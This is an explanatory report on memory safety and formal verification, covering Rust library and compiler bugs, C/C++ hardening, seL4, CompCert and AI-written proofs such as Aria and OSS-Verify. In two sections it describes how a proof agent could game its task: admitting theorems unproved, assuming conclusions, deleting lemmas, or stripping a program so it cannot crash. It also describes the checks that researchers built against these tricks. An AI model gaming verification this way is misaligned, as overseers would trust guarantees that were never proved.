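Rust's guarantee also depends on its standard library, the code for lists, text, files and so on that comes with the language. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) reports that the library contains about 7,500 unsafe functions, plus 3,000 safe functions that contain unsafe code. If that code is wrong, even a program with no unsafe blocks can corrupt memory.

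In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported that this can happen. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes how the lab used Hyenas, an AI-powered scanning system, to find several memory-safety bugs in the library, including some that entirely safe code can trigger. Bae traces them to three kinds of misplaced trust:

- **Trusting code not to panic.** Suppose a library function is rearranging a list and calls a function that the user supplied. For a moment, the same item may be in two places. If the user's function panics then, Rust's clean-up code could free the item twice.
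- **Trusting the user's code to be correct.** A library function might ask a user-defined collection how many items it holds and reserve that much space. If the answer is too low and unsafe code relies on it, the function writes past the end.
- **Trusting the underlying system.** The library might ask the operating system to fill a buffer and believe its report of how many bytes it wrote. If the number is too high, the program could read memory that nothing has filled.

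Rust experts have known about the first two patterns for years but still find them hard to avoid. It is now possible to find bugs at the boundary with the operating system too. Bae concludes that Rust's high standard is hard to meet but worth keeping.

The compiler also has bugs, and Anthropic's search for logic bugs found dozens of them. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line safe program that reads freed memory because of one of these bugs. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) covers a separate flaw, reported in October, that has the same effect. The Rust project gave that flaw high priority but said that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. Most developers are unlikely to write such code by accident, so the flaw matters more to anyone who runs strangers' Rust code and relies on the compiler to restrict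 what it can do.

So Rust's guarantee holds only if the compiler and all the unsafe code beneath a program are correct. That is still a big improvement on C, where any line of any program could contain a memory error. Cook and colleagues count more than 74 reports, filed over three years, of bugs in Rust that break its safety rules, but only 18 CVEs in the standard library's history. Fixing a library bug also protects every program that uses the affected function, although developers usually have to rebuild their programs first.

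### The contest to verify the standard library

The Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services started a contest in November 2024 to prove that Rust's standard library is free of undefined behavior, which includes memory errors. They split the work into challenges with cash rewards. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports more than 450 proposed changes from at least 21 outside contributors.

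Most of the proofs use Kani, a tool from AWS. Someone writes a harness, a short piece of code that works like a test but calls a function with symbols that stand for every possible input. Kani then checks every path through the function for errors such as out-of-bounds access. Some functions are safe only if the caller follows certain rules, so they also need a contract, a formal statement of what the caller must ensure and what the function then guarantees.

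Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in 15 months, but by October 2025 growth in contracts had stalled, with most of the library untouched. AWS then built Autoharness, which generates harnesses automatically.

| Functions in the standard library | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 33,955 |
| Autoharness generated a harness | 16,748 |
| Kani completed the automatic proof | 11,970 |
| Proved against a contract, by either method | 989 |

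The automatic proofs therefore cover 35% of the library, but 10,194 of them are for safe functions with no unsafe code directly inside. Only 1,776 are for functions that are unsafe or contain unsafe code, about 17% of all such functions. Cook and colleagues caution that 622 of those 1,776 proofs are ambiguous, because each is for an unsafe function with no contract, and Kani may not check for the danger that led the function's author to mark it unsafe. For example, Kani doesn't detect data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination.

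Some of the handwritten proofs are stronger. One, made with the tool VeriFast, covers 19 functions of the library's linked list, in which each item stores the addresses of its neighbors. The proof holds for lists of any length, but VeriFast doesn't check all of Rust's rules about when two references may point to the same memory.

AI has played only a small part in the contest. Autoharness follows fixed rules. The team has tried using a language model to turn programmers' safety comments into contracts, but people still have to review the results, and nobody has measured how accurate they are. Writing contracts is an obvious use for better models, since missing contracts are one of the main obstacles.

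When Cook and colleagues wrote their paper, the contest had found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which they took as a sign that Rust's existing tests worked well. FORGE's later findings suggest they were too optimistic. A likely reason the contest found none is that Autoharness skips 9,635 generic functions, which work with types that the user chooses. User-supplied code mostly enters the library through these functions, and two of FORGE's three patterns involve trusting that code.

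### Protecting C and C++ without translating them

Defenders can also leave the source code in C or C++ and add protection when they compile or run it.

| Protection | Memory errors it stops | Typical slowdown | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | Out-of-bounds access through standard containers | About 0.3% on Google's servers | Google's servers and Chrome |
| Fil-C | Out-of-bounds access and use after free | Takes 1.5 to 4 times as long | Few official releases |
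| Memory tagging | Most out-of-bounds access and use after free | Usually a few percent | iPhone 17; optional on recent Pixels |
| CHERI | Out-of-bounds access, and use after free with extra software | A few percent expected in finished chips | Research boards and small embedded chips |
| Sandboxing | None, but it limits the damage | Depends on how often data crosses the boundary | Major browsers and phones |

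The option that takes the least work is a hardened standard library. C++ programs usually keep lists in containers that store their own size but traditionally don't check it on every access. The hardened version adds this check and stops the program if the check fails. Google turned it on across hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and reported in 2024 that it had exposed more than 1,000 bugs. Hardening the library doesn't protect code that uses bare addresses, such as the earlier `read_name` parser. For that code, Apple has a compiler extension that lets C programmers state which variable holds a buffer's length, so the compiler can add the check.

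Fil-C, a compiler for C and C++, goes much further. According to *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026), it gives every pointer hidden information about the memory that pointer may access, and uses a garbage collector to manage freed memory. The C version of `read_name`, if compiled with Fil-C, would stop when the declared length is 200, as the Rust version does.

Fil-C has started an argument about whether it is safer than Rust. Its creator calls Rust memory-unsafe because programmers can bypass Rust's checks with `unsafe`. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, has proposed a mode for Zig similar to Fil-C and called it "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)". Sarnacki suspects that much of this criticism of Rust is disingenuous, but would still like popular C projects to offer Fil-C versions.

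Fil-C does check code that Rust programmers would put in unsafe blocks, as the critics say. But it finds errors only when the program runs, so a use-after-free bug that Rust would have rejected during development becomes a crash for the user. Every library in the program also has to be compiled with Fil-C. The slowdown may hardly matter for a program that spends most of its time waiting for a network, but it would probably be unacceptable for a video decoder or a browser's JavaScript engine.

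Memory tagging puts the checks in the processor. On Arm chips, each 16-byte block of memory gets one of 16 tags, and so does each pointer. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. When a program frees memory and reuses it, the memory normally gets a new tag. If the system chooses tags at random, an old pointer still has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so the processor catches about 94% of attempts to use one. An attack that needs three such matches in a row works about once in 4,096 attempts.

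Because tags apply to whole blocks, the check can miss small over-reads. If the ten-byte message from the earlier example has a 16-byte block to itself, the parser can read six bytes past the end of the message before it reaches a block with a different tag. Apple always keeps tagging on for the iPhone 17's kernel and more than 70 system processes, while Android users with supported phones can turn it on through Advanced Protection. Researchers showed in 2024 that attackers could learn the tags on some chips through side effects of how the processor runs code, and Apple designed its version to resist this.

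CHERI is a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may use, and the processor prevents programs from forging these limits, so the protection doesn't rely on chance. Microsoft estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019. Most existing code needs few changes. Researchers adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). The main problem is that CHERI requires new processors, which ordinary phones and computers don't have yet.

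Sandboxing limits what an attacker can do with a flaw but leaves the flaw in place. Browsers already sandbox web pages, and Firefox also isolates several individual libraries, including its spell checker. A sandbox can contain some logic bugs as well as memory errors, but only until the attacker finds a way out.

### How much is a rewrite still worth?

These protections can remove much of the reason for rewriting old code. Suppose that, without tagging, rewriting a phone app would prevent $1 million in expected losses from memory errors. If every phone has tagging and it blocks 15 of every 16 attacks, the rewrite would prevent only $62,500. If only 30% of users have such phones, it would still prevent about $719,000. These figures overstate the benefit of tagging because attackers can sometimes try again or find ways around it.

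Rust keeps some advantages even where the other protections work well. Most of those protections guard a whole reserved block of memory, so they may miss an overflow from one part of a data structure into the next, which safe Rust would prevent. They also leave the bug in the program, where it can still cause a crash. But a recompiled C program has the same source code as the old one, so nobody has to check that it does the same thing. That avoids most of the behavior changes that caused trouble in uutils.

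For old C and C++ code, it therefore makes sense to turn on the protections that take little effort first and rewrite only where serious risk remains. A rarely used command-line tool could switch to Fil-C. A video decoder that runs on millions of older phones is a better candidate for Rust, because Fil-C would slow it down too much and those phones lack memory tagging. Once a component is in Rust, its developers may be able to remove other protections, as Google did with the sandbox around its GIF decoder.

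## What have verified kernels and compilers shown?

Unlike Rust or memory tagging, a proof can rule out logic bugs as well as memory errors. Long before AI could help, a few teams used proof assistants to prove substantial programs correct. Two of the best known are seL4, an operating-system kernel whose first full proof dates from 2009, and CompCert, a C compiler. People have used and tested both for well over a decade, so there is good evidence about how reliable proved code is in practice.

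### What the seL4 proofs cover

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In Linux it includes drivers, file systems and network code, and a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so nearly all of this code runs in ordinary programs outside the kernel. The kernel itself only passes messages between programs, allocates memory and processor time, and controls what each program may access. Heiser (2026), who helped create the kernel, writes in *seL4* that a mainstream kernel typically has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel.

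The proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel, from the most general to the most detailed:

1. The abstract specification sets out what each operation should do, but not how. For example, it might let the kernel run any program that is ready.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, such as the rule for choosing which program runs next.
3. The C code implements those algorithms.
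4. The machine code is what the processor runs.

At each level, the proof shows that the more detailed description never does anything that the one above it forbids. If B(x) stands for everything that x can do, the result is:

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

To prove one of these links, the team defines which states of the C code match which states of the specification. It then shows that whenever the C code moves between two states, the specification allows a move between the matching states. If both start in matching states, the proof covers runs of any length. The specification never allows a buffer overflow or a crash, so the proved code can't have either.

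For the last link, from C to machine code, the developers compile seL4 with GCC, an ordinary, unverified compiler, and a separate tool then checks that the machine code does what the C code should. This check is useful because compilers make mistakes. The July 2026 release of seL4, for example, fixed one that GCC 14.2 made in a system call on RISC-V processors.

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification is bad. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes further proofs that the abstract specification enforces three security properties. Integrity means a program can't change data without permission. Availability means it can't take away another program's resources. Confidentiality means it can't learn what a program isolated from it is doing. Because the code does only what the specification allows, the code has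 these properties too, although confidentiality needs some extra care.

If a car runs seL4 and its designers set up the system properly, the proof means that a hacked music player can't change the brake controller's data. But if they give the music player write access to the brake controller's memory, seL4 will allow the writes.

The team has to redo part of the work for each type of processor. On August 21, 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a proof of confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design in most phones. It had already proved functional correctness (that the C code matches the specification) in 2024 and integrity in 2025. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the AArch64 security proofs needed new techniques because this version of seL4 supports virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents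 can stay in the hardware when the kernel switches between programs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the machine-code proof only for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, so AArch64 users apparently still have to trust the compiler.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what is in seL4's trusted computing base. About 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) and 1,200 lines of boot code have no proof. The proofs also depend on the processor working as documented and the kernel managing the processor's caches correctly.

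The proof also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel. Network cards and disks often write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty one could do this. Developers therefore have to verify the drivers for such devices or restrict the devices in some other way.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. Two programs that share a processor also share its caches, so one can sometimes learn about the other by measuring how long its own work takes. The kernel could prevent some of this by clearing the shared state whenever it switches programs. However, Sison (2026) cites tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing much of that state, and no kernel can fully close these leaks on such hardware.

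These gaps have caused real problems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache-handling bug, present in every earlier version, that could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones. A less serious bug, in the code that switches between programs, also affected verified Arm systems. The worst flaw could let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but it affected only an x86 setup that had no proof.

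The proved code has a much better record. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of proved code since 2009. Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines would predict 10 to 30. seL4's developers are judging their own work, and far fewer people attack seL4 than Linux. But they also report small defects in every kind of unproved code in the verified versions of the kernel. The same project produced both parts, so careful programming alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

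Bug hunters can also use the list of assumptions to decide where to look. A few thousand lines of unproved code are much easier to search than a whole conventional kernel. For seL4 version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues that this release fixed.

### CompCert and the random programs

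Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA built CompCert, a compiler that they proved correct in Rocq. Its main theorem concerns a source program S and its compiled version T:

*If S has no undefined behavior and CompCert turns it into T, then everything T can do is something S can do.*

The first condition excludes programs with memory errors, such as the original `read_name` parser. A verified compiler protects against bugs in the compiler but doesn't remove bugs from the source code.

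CompCert translates a program in a series of small steps, and Leroy proved that each one preserves the program's meaning. For some difficult steps, an unproved routine computes an answer and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. CompCert also relies on some tools that the proof doesn't cover, including the assembler, which turns its output into machine code. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Leroy reported that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at its second optimization level.

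Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, much as in differential fuzzing.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other widely used open-source compiler system. The testing also found bugs in the verified compiler CompCert, but in different places. Some were in its front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. Others came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore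 produce an invalid instruction, though the assembler caught the error.

Researchers found bugs in the optimizing middle stages of every C compiler they tested except CompCert, which had proofs for those stages. By early 2011, they had used about six CPU-years (the work of one processor running for six years) to test CompCert, and could no longer make its development version produce wrong code.

This is stronger evidence than seL4's own bug record, because outsiders did the testing and used the same method on every compiler. It doesn't show that CompCert is bug-free, since Csmith can only find bugs that its random programs trigger.

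### A helicopter under attack

DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its engineers used seL4 to separate critical software, such as flight planning, from less trusted software that ran on Linux. They assumed attackers might take over the Linux part.

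According to Klein and colleagues, a red team (people hired to attack the system) started with full control of a Linux virtual machine on the helicopter but couldn't break out of it or interfere with the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the program's test vehicles. In 2021, DARPA invited attendees at the DEF CON hacking conference to try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

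Both tests support the claim that seL4 isolates programs in practice, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the proof. The engineers had also redesigned the helicopter's software, and dividing it into separate parts might have stopped many attacks even with an unverified microkernel. The proof makes it less likely that a flaw in the kernel would break that separation.

The Linux software was still as vulnerable as before. Developers who use seL4 can therefore keep old code that nobody has time to prove or rewrite, as long as they can accept an attacker taking control of that part. This is similar to a browser sandbox, except that seL4's isolation has been formally proven.

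### Verified code in ordinary software

Many people use verified code without knowing it. Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University, aimed to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified code, piece by piece. Its developers wrote code and proofs together in a language called F*, then automatically converted the code to C and assembly.

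*Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reports that Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and the WireGuard private-network software all use the project's verified cryptography. The code had to be fast because few developers would accept slower encryption. Microsoft Research's *Project Everest* reports that the project's code matched the speed of the fastest OpenSSL code for AES-GCM, an encryption method that 90% of secure internet connections used at the time.

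The project's parser tool, EverParse, takes a programmer's description of a message format and generates C code that reads those messages, with a proof that the code is safe. For the earlier `read_name` example, the description would specify that the first byte gives the length of the name, that the length can't exceed 64, and that the name must fit inside the message. EverParse would generate both checks, so the programmer couldn't forget to write them. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used EverParse to check the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves its virtual networks.

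Some of the original plan proved too ambitious. The team never tackled the web protocol HTTPS itself, and it didn't finish verifying its code for the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on encryption keys. But the team's analysis found several problems in the draft of TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, and these were fixed before the standard was published.

Cryptography is unusually well suited to proof because the mathematics already gives a precise specification, the code is short, and a mistake can be disastrous. A word processor would be much harder to specify.

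### Where verified distributed systems failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes of distributed systems. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their shared data consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash.

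By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

| Location of the bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk or users | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

One of the Verdi bugs could cause a server to lose data if it crashed while saving a snapshot of its state. The proved code relied on the unproved code around it to save that state safely, but the unproved code failed to do so. An error in a verification tool can be worse, since it may lead people to trust a proof that doesn't exist.

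The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved, although such mistakes are common in unverified distributed systems. As with seL4 and CompCert, the proved part held up well, and the bugs were in code or descriptions that somebody had assumed were right.

Developers can test these boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that focuses on them, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Conventional testing is therefore still worthwhile after a proof, and it can focus on a much smaller area. Mistakes in specifications are harder to catch this way, and they matter more when AI writes the specification.

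### What the proofs cost

Published figures for seL4 differ, mostly because they count different things. Kleppmann gives 8,700 lines of C for the 2009 kernel, and Heiser gives 8,500. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organization where the seL4 team then worked, gives 8,830 for a later version. The kernel has since grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines.

The proof took about 20 person-years, or 11 without the tools and general theories that the team had to develop. It was about 200,000 lines long at first. It had grown to more than 600,000 when Klein and colleagues wrote their paper, and to over a million by 2026, as the team added security properties and new processors.

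The table converts the effort into money at the $280,000 a year used earlier for a Rust engineer. Proof experts may well cost more.

| Project | Code | Effort | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, with tools | 8,700 lines | 20 person-years | $640 |
| seL4, without tools | 8,700 lines | 11 person-years | $350 |
| CompCert | about 5,900 lines | 3 person-years | $140 |
| EverCrypt | 41,000 lines | 3 person-years | $20 |

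CompCert's 2009 version had 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which about 14% defined the compiler itself. The developers of EverCrypt, Everest's main cryptographic library, wrote 107,000 lines of code and proof to produce 41,000 lines of C and assembly. EverCrypt took relatively little effort partly because of years of earlier work on F*, which passes many small proof steps to an automatic solver. The seL4 figures exclude the effort of writing the kernel.

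By comparison, the earlier estimates for rewriting a program in Rust by hand were $1.57 to $17 per line. Klein and colleagues calculated that seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems (the computers inside machines such as cars). But they found that it cost less than the traditional process for certifying the most critical software, which involves a lot of testing and paperwork and doesn't provide a proof.

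Klein and colleagues found that specification length grew in proportion to code length, but proof effort grew roughly with the square of specification length. If that pattern held, a kernel ten times the size of seL4 would take 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years.

Dividing a program into independent parts helps. If the whole has a specification of size n and developers split it into k equal parts, the effort falls from n² to:

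k × (n/k)² = n²/k

With ten parts, the estimate falls from 2,000 person-years to 200. Heiser considers this very optimistic, because the parts also need specifications for how they interact. The square rule is also uncertain. Other researchers checked about 200 proofs in a public archive and found that only about 50 fit the rule well, though most of the best fits were proofs about software.

### Why so few programs have a proof

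Cost is the most obvious obstacle to verification. Kleppmann points out that users suffer most of the harm from bugs, so a developer has little reason to spend millions of dollars preventing it. Experts are also scarce, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's.

The proof also needs maintenance whenever the code changes, and this can be slow. In 2018, researchers published the design of seL4's real-time features, which guarantee processor time to urgent tasks. Proofcraft didn't finish proving the new kernel code correct on RISC-V until June 2026, and the AArch64 proof is still under way. For eight years, a carmaker that wanted those features had to use a version of seL4 without a full proof. Everest's developers check their proofs automatically after changes, and a full build takes about two hours on a large server.

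Users also have to accept restrictions. The 2013 confidentiality proof required them to turn off direct memory access and device interrupts, the signals that tell a processor when new data has arrived. Until 2026, anyone who wanted that guarantee also had to set how much time each group of programs would get before they started the system, and could not change it afterward. Proofcraft has since made this more flexible. The proofs still cover only one processor core, while even cheap phones have several. Work on a multicore version is in progress.

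seL4 is also hard to use. It has no file system, network software or device drivers, so somebody has to build these on top. Heiser says that most successful projects so far have worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates from their university. Ready-made systems based on seL4 have recently made this easier, and the electric-car maker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024.

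The most successful projects designed their software for proof from the start. The seL4 team wrote a specification and a prototype before the C code. They also designed the kernel without its own memory allocator, so programs must supply any memory the kernel needs to serve them. This simplifies the proof of availability, because one program can't make the kernel use up another's memory.

LionsOS, a newer system built on seL4, extends this approach to the rest of the operating system. Most parts in one of its reference designs have fewer than 500 lines of code. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify parts this small, and the LionsOS developers expect to finish verifying the system in 2027.

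Most existing software has none of these advantages. Its parts depend on each other in complicated ways, and often nobody has written down exactly what they should do. It was usually more practical for human experts to write a new program than to prove an old one correct, although Anthropic has now used AI to prove security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries.

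## How much real software can AI now prove correct?

In 2024, an AI system called COPRA proved 48.3% of 118 theorems sampled from CompCert, the verified C compiler. By late 2026, AI agents had rebuilt the proofs for CompCert's entire verified core in a different proof assistant. Other agents had proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash on any input smaller than 64 MB. But most of the programs with AI-written proofs are small, and many of the proofs establish much less than seL4's.

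### How an agent writes a proof

The agent writes a proof, the proof assistant checks it and reports any error, and the agent uses the report to try again. For example, one step of the proof about the patched `read_name` parser could look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem write_in_bounds (b len a : Nat)
    (checked : len ≤ 64)
    (written : b ≤ a ∧ a < b + len) :
    a < b + 64 := by
  omega
```

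Everything before `by` is the statement. In words, if the declared length is at most 64 and the copy writes to address `a`, then `a` lies before the end of the 64-byte buffer that starts at `b`. The last line is the proof, which calls `omega`, a Lean procedure that solves problems about whole-number inequalities.

If the model had instead cited a nonexistent theorem called `copy_is_safe`, Lean would have rejected the proof and reported the unknown name, and the model could have tried something else.

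*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that runs this loop without human help. Aria gives a lemma (a theorem used as a step towards a larger result) to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent. The agent reads the surrounding files and chooses its own way to prove the lemma. If Rocq rejects the attempt, Aria sends back the failed step and the goal still to be proved. The agent gets up to 30 attempts.

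The proof assistant's kernel, the part that makes the final decision, checks each step against fixed logical rules, regardless of how confident the model was. An invented step therefore wastes time but does no other harm. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, so in principle nobody has to read it. Langley's two exceptions are that developers may have to adapt the proof when the code changes, which is easier if it has a clear structure, and that a very complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

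An agent can still cheat by changing the task. Rocq has a command, `Admitted`, that accepts a theorem without a proof so that people can prove it later. An agent could use this command, add the conclusion as an assumption, or delete a difficult lemma. Aria blocks the first two and checks that every lemma is still there with its original wording. Other systems need similar checks, because the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted.

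### From half the theorems to all of them

Kan and colleagues list the success rates of earlier AI systems that write Rocq proofs. The table compares some of them with Aria.

| System | Year | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | 13,137 from many projects | 12.2% |
| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | 501 from CompCert | 19.4% |
| PALM | 2024 | 10,842 from many projects | 40.4% |
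| COPRA | 2024 | 118 from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 from many projects | 32.0% |
| Aria | 2026 | 4,864 from four projects | 100% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the systems attempted different theorems. But Aria also proved all 318 theorems in reglang, a library about the mathematics of text patterns, where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight.

Most of Aria's theorems came from Iris, a framework for proving properties of programs whose threads share memory. An expert can take hours or days to prove a single Iris lemma. Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 4,257 lemmas in the framework's four core modules. It also proved 217 lemmas about types in Rust's standard library, such as `Mutex`, which lets only one thread at a time use a piece of data. Those 217 lemmas describe a simplified mathematical version of Rust, so they don't rule out bugs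 like the ones FORGE found in the real library.

Kan and colleagues attribute the improvement to giving the agent more freedom. Earlier systems made the model follow a fixed strategy, such as predicting one proof step at a time. A stronger model probably also explains much of the improvement.

Verifying a new program would also be harder than the perfect score suggests, because experts had already worked out which lemmas Iris needed and stated each one correctly. The proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen many of them in training. The 72 lemmas that Aria proved in an unfinished Lean version of Iris are a slightly better test because nobody had moved them to Lean yet, but the Rocq originals existed.

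Agents have done well on textbook material too. Microsoft's RiSE research team used language models to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures in F*, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. This took weeks and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof, or about 2,000 per algorithm. Unlike most existing software, however, textbook algorithms have clear specifications.

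### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem found a way around the missing specifications, and published their results on October 22, 2026. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the method, which they call OSS-Verify. It starts with the fuzz tests that developers already maintain for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short function that receives an input and passes it to the library. For `read_name`, it might look like this:

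```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size > 0) read_name(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

OSS-Verify turns this function into a theorem. If P is the compiled program, x is an input, and e is the behavior of the operating system, the theorem is roughly:

*For every x smaller than 64 MB and every e that the model allows, P exits normally.*

Here e includes how the operating system responds to the program's requests and where it puts the program's data in memory. The 64 MB limit is a setting that researchers can raise, but then the agent has to redo the proof.

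The pipeline first compiles the library and its test into a single RISC-V program with sanitizers switched on. The sanitizers turn memory errors into crashes, so a proof that the program never crashes also rules out the errors they detect. The pipeline then combines the program with Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and automatically generates the exact statement to be proved. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.

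If the test can reach a bug in the library, the theorem is false, so Claude patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that one. An agent could abuse this step by removing most of the program, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalized patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

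Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of seL4's original proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. At that size, 239 proofs would total 143 million lines, which is roughly consistent with OpenNET's figure. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a much higher total of a billion lines, or more than four million per entry point, which is hard to reconcile with the typical size.

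The length says little about how much the proofs achieve. seL4's proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of these proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. But some fuzz tests check more than that. A test for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if it differs from the original. Proving that this test never fails also proves that, for every input x within the limit:

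decompress(compress(x)) = x

Claude also proved a few stronger properties. According to OpenNET, it showed that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved that it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard version of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so involved edge cases the researchers already knew about.

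The main weakness of using fuzz tests is that each one usually calls the library in a single way. A test might open a file, read from it once and close it. As Lim and colleagues point out, a proof about that test doesn't cover a program that reads from the file twice, which ordinary programs often do. The study has therefore proved that 239 particular ways of using the 123 libraries are free of memory errors, for far more inputs than a fuzzer could try, but it hasn't proved this for the libraries as a whole.

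### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most have x86 or Arm processors, and their programs use a C library called glibc, while the programs in the Anthropic study use a simpler one called musl. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started working to close this gap in mid-September 2026. By October 30, they had published a proof about a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc. Leip believes this is the first such proof.

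The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the complexity. Before a simple C program begins its own work, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. It also uses different versions of some functions depending on the processor. On the machine Zellic used, the function that compares two pieces of text had 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the musl version for RISC-V.

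Zellic's proof covers every run of the program, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it exits. If the program gets through glibc's startup code, it ends in the specified way. The theorem allows a crash during startup, but it limits what the program can do before crashing. The proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that works as expected and no outside interference.

Zellic's team, combining frontier AI models with expert guidance, took about six weeks to build a model of x86 and prove something useful with it. The result is still far from a proof about a library as it runs on people's computers. glibc chooses different code for different processors, so a proof for one processor may not hold for another. Zellic's model also requires glibc to be compiled into the program, while most Linux programs load it separately when they start.

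### Signal's encryption

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, which its researchers had used on the messaging app Signal. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Cryptographers have studied its design closely, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that coding errors can weaken a sound design. For example, a program might reuse an encryption key when the design calls for a new one each time. The program wouldn't crash, and neither Rust nor a sanitizer would detect the mistake.

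Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that DeepMind's AI agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. This proves more than the absence of crashes.

EconoTimes reports that the proof covers a compiled test program that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages using libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption code. The proof doesn't cover all of libsignal or the whole app. For instance, it excludes group chats.

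Schock (2026) writes in *AlphaProof Code*, a German news report, that human experts decided what DeepMind would prove, and agents based on the model Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs in Lean in four weeks. Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. People had to review only about 1% of the code because the proof checker checked the rest.

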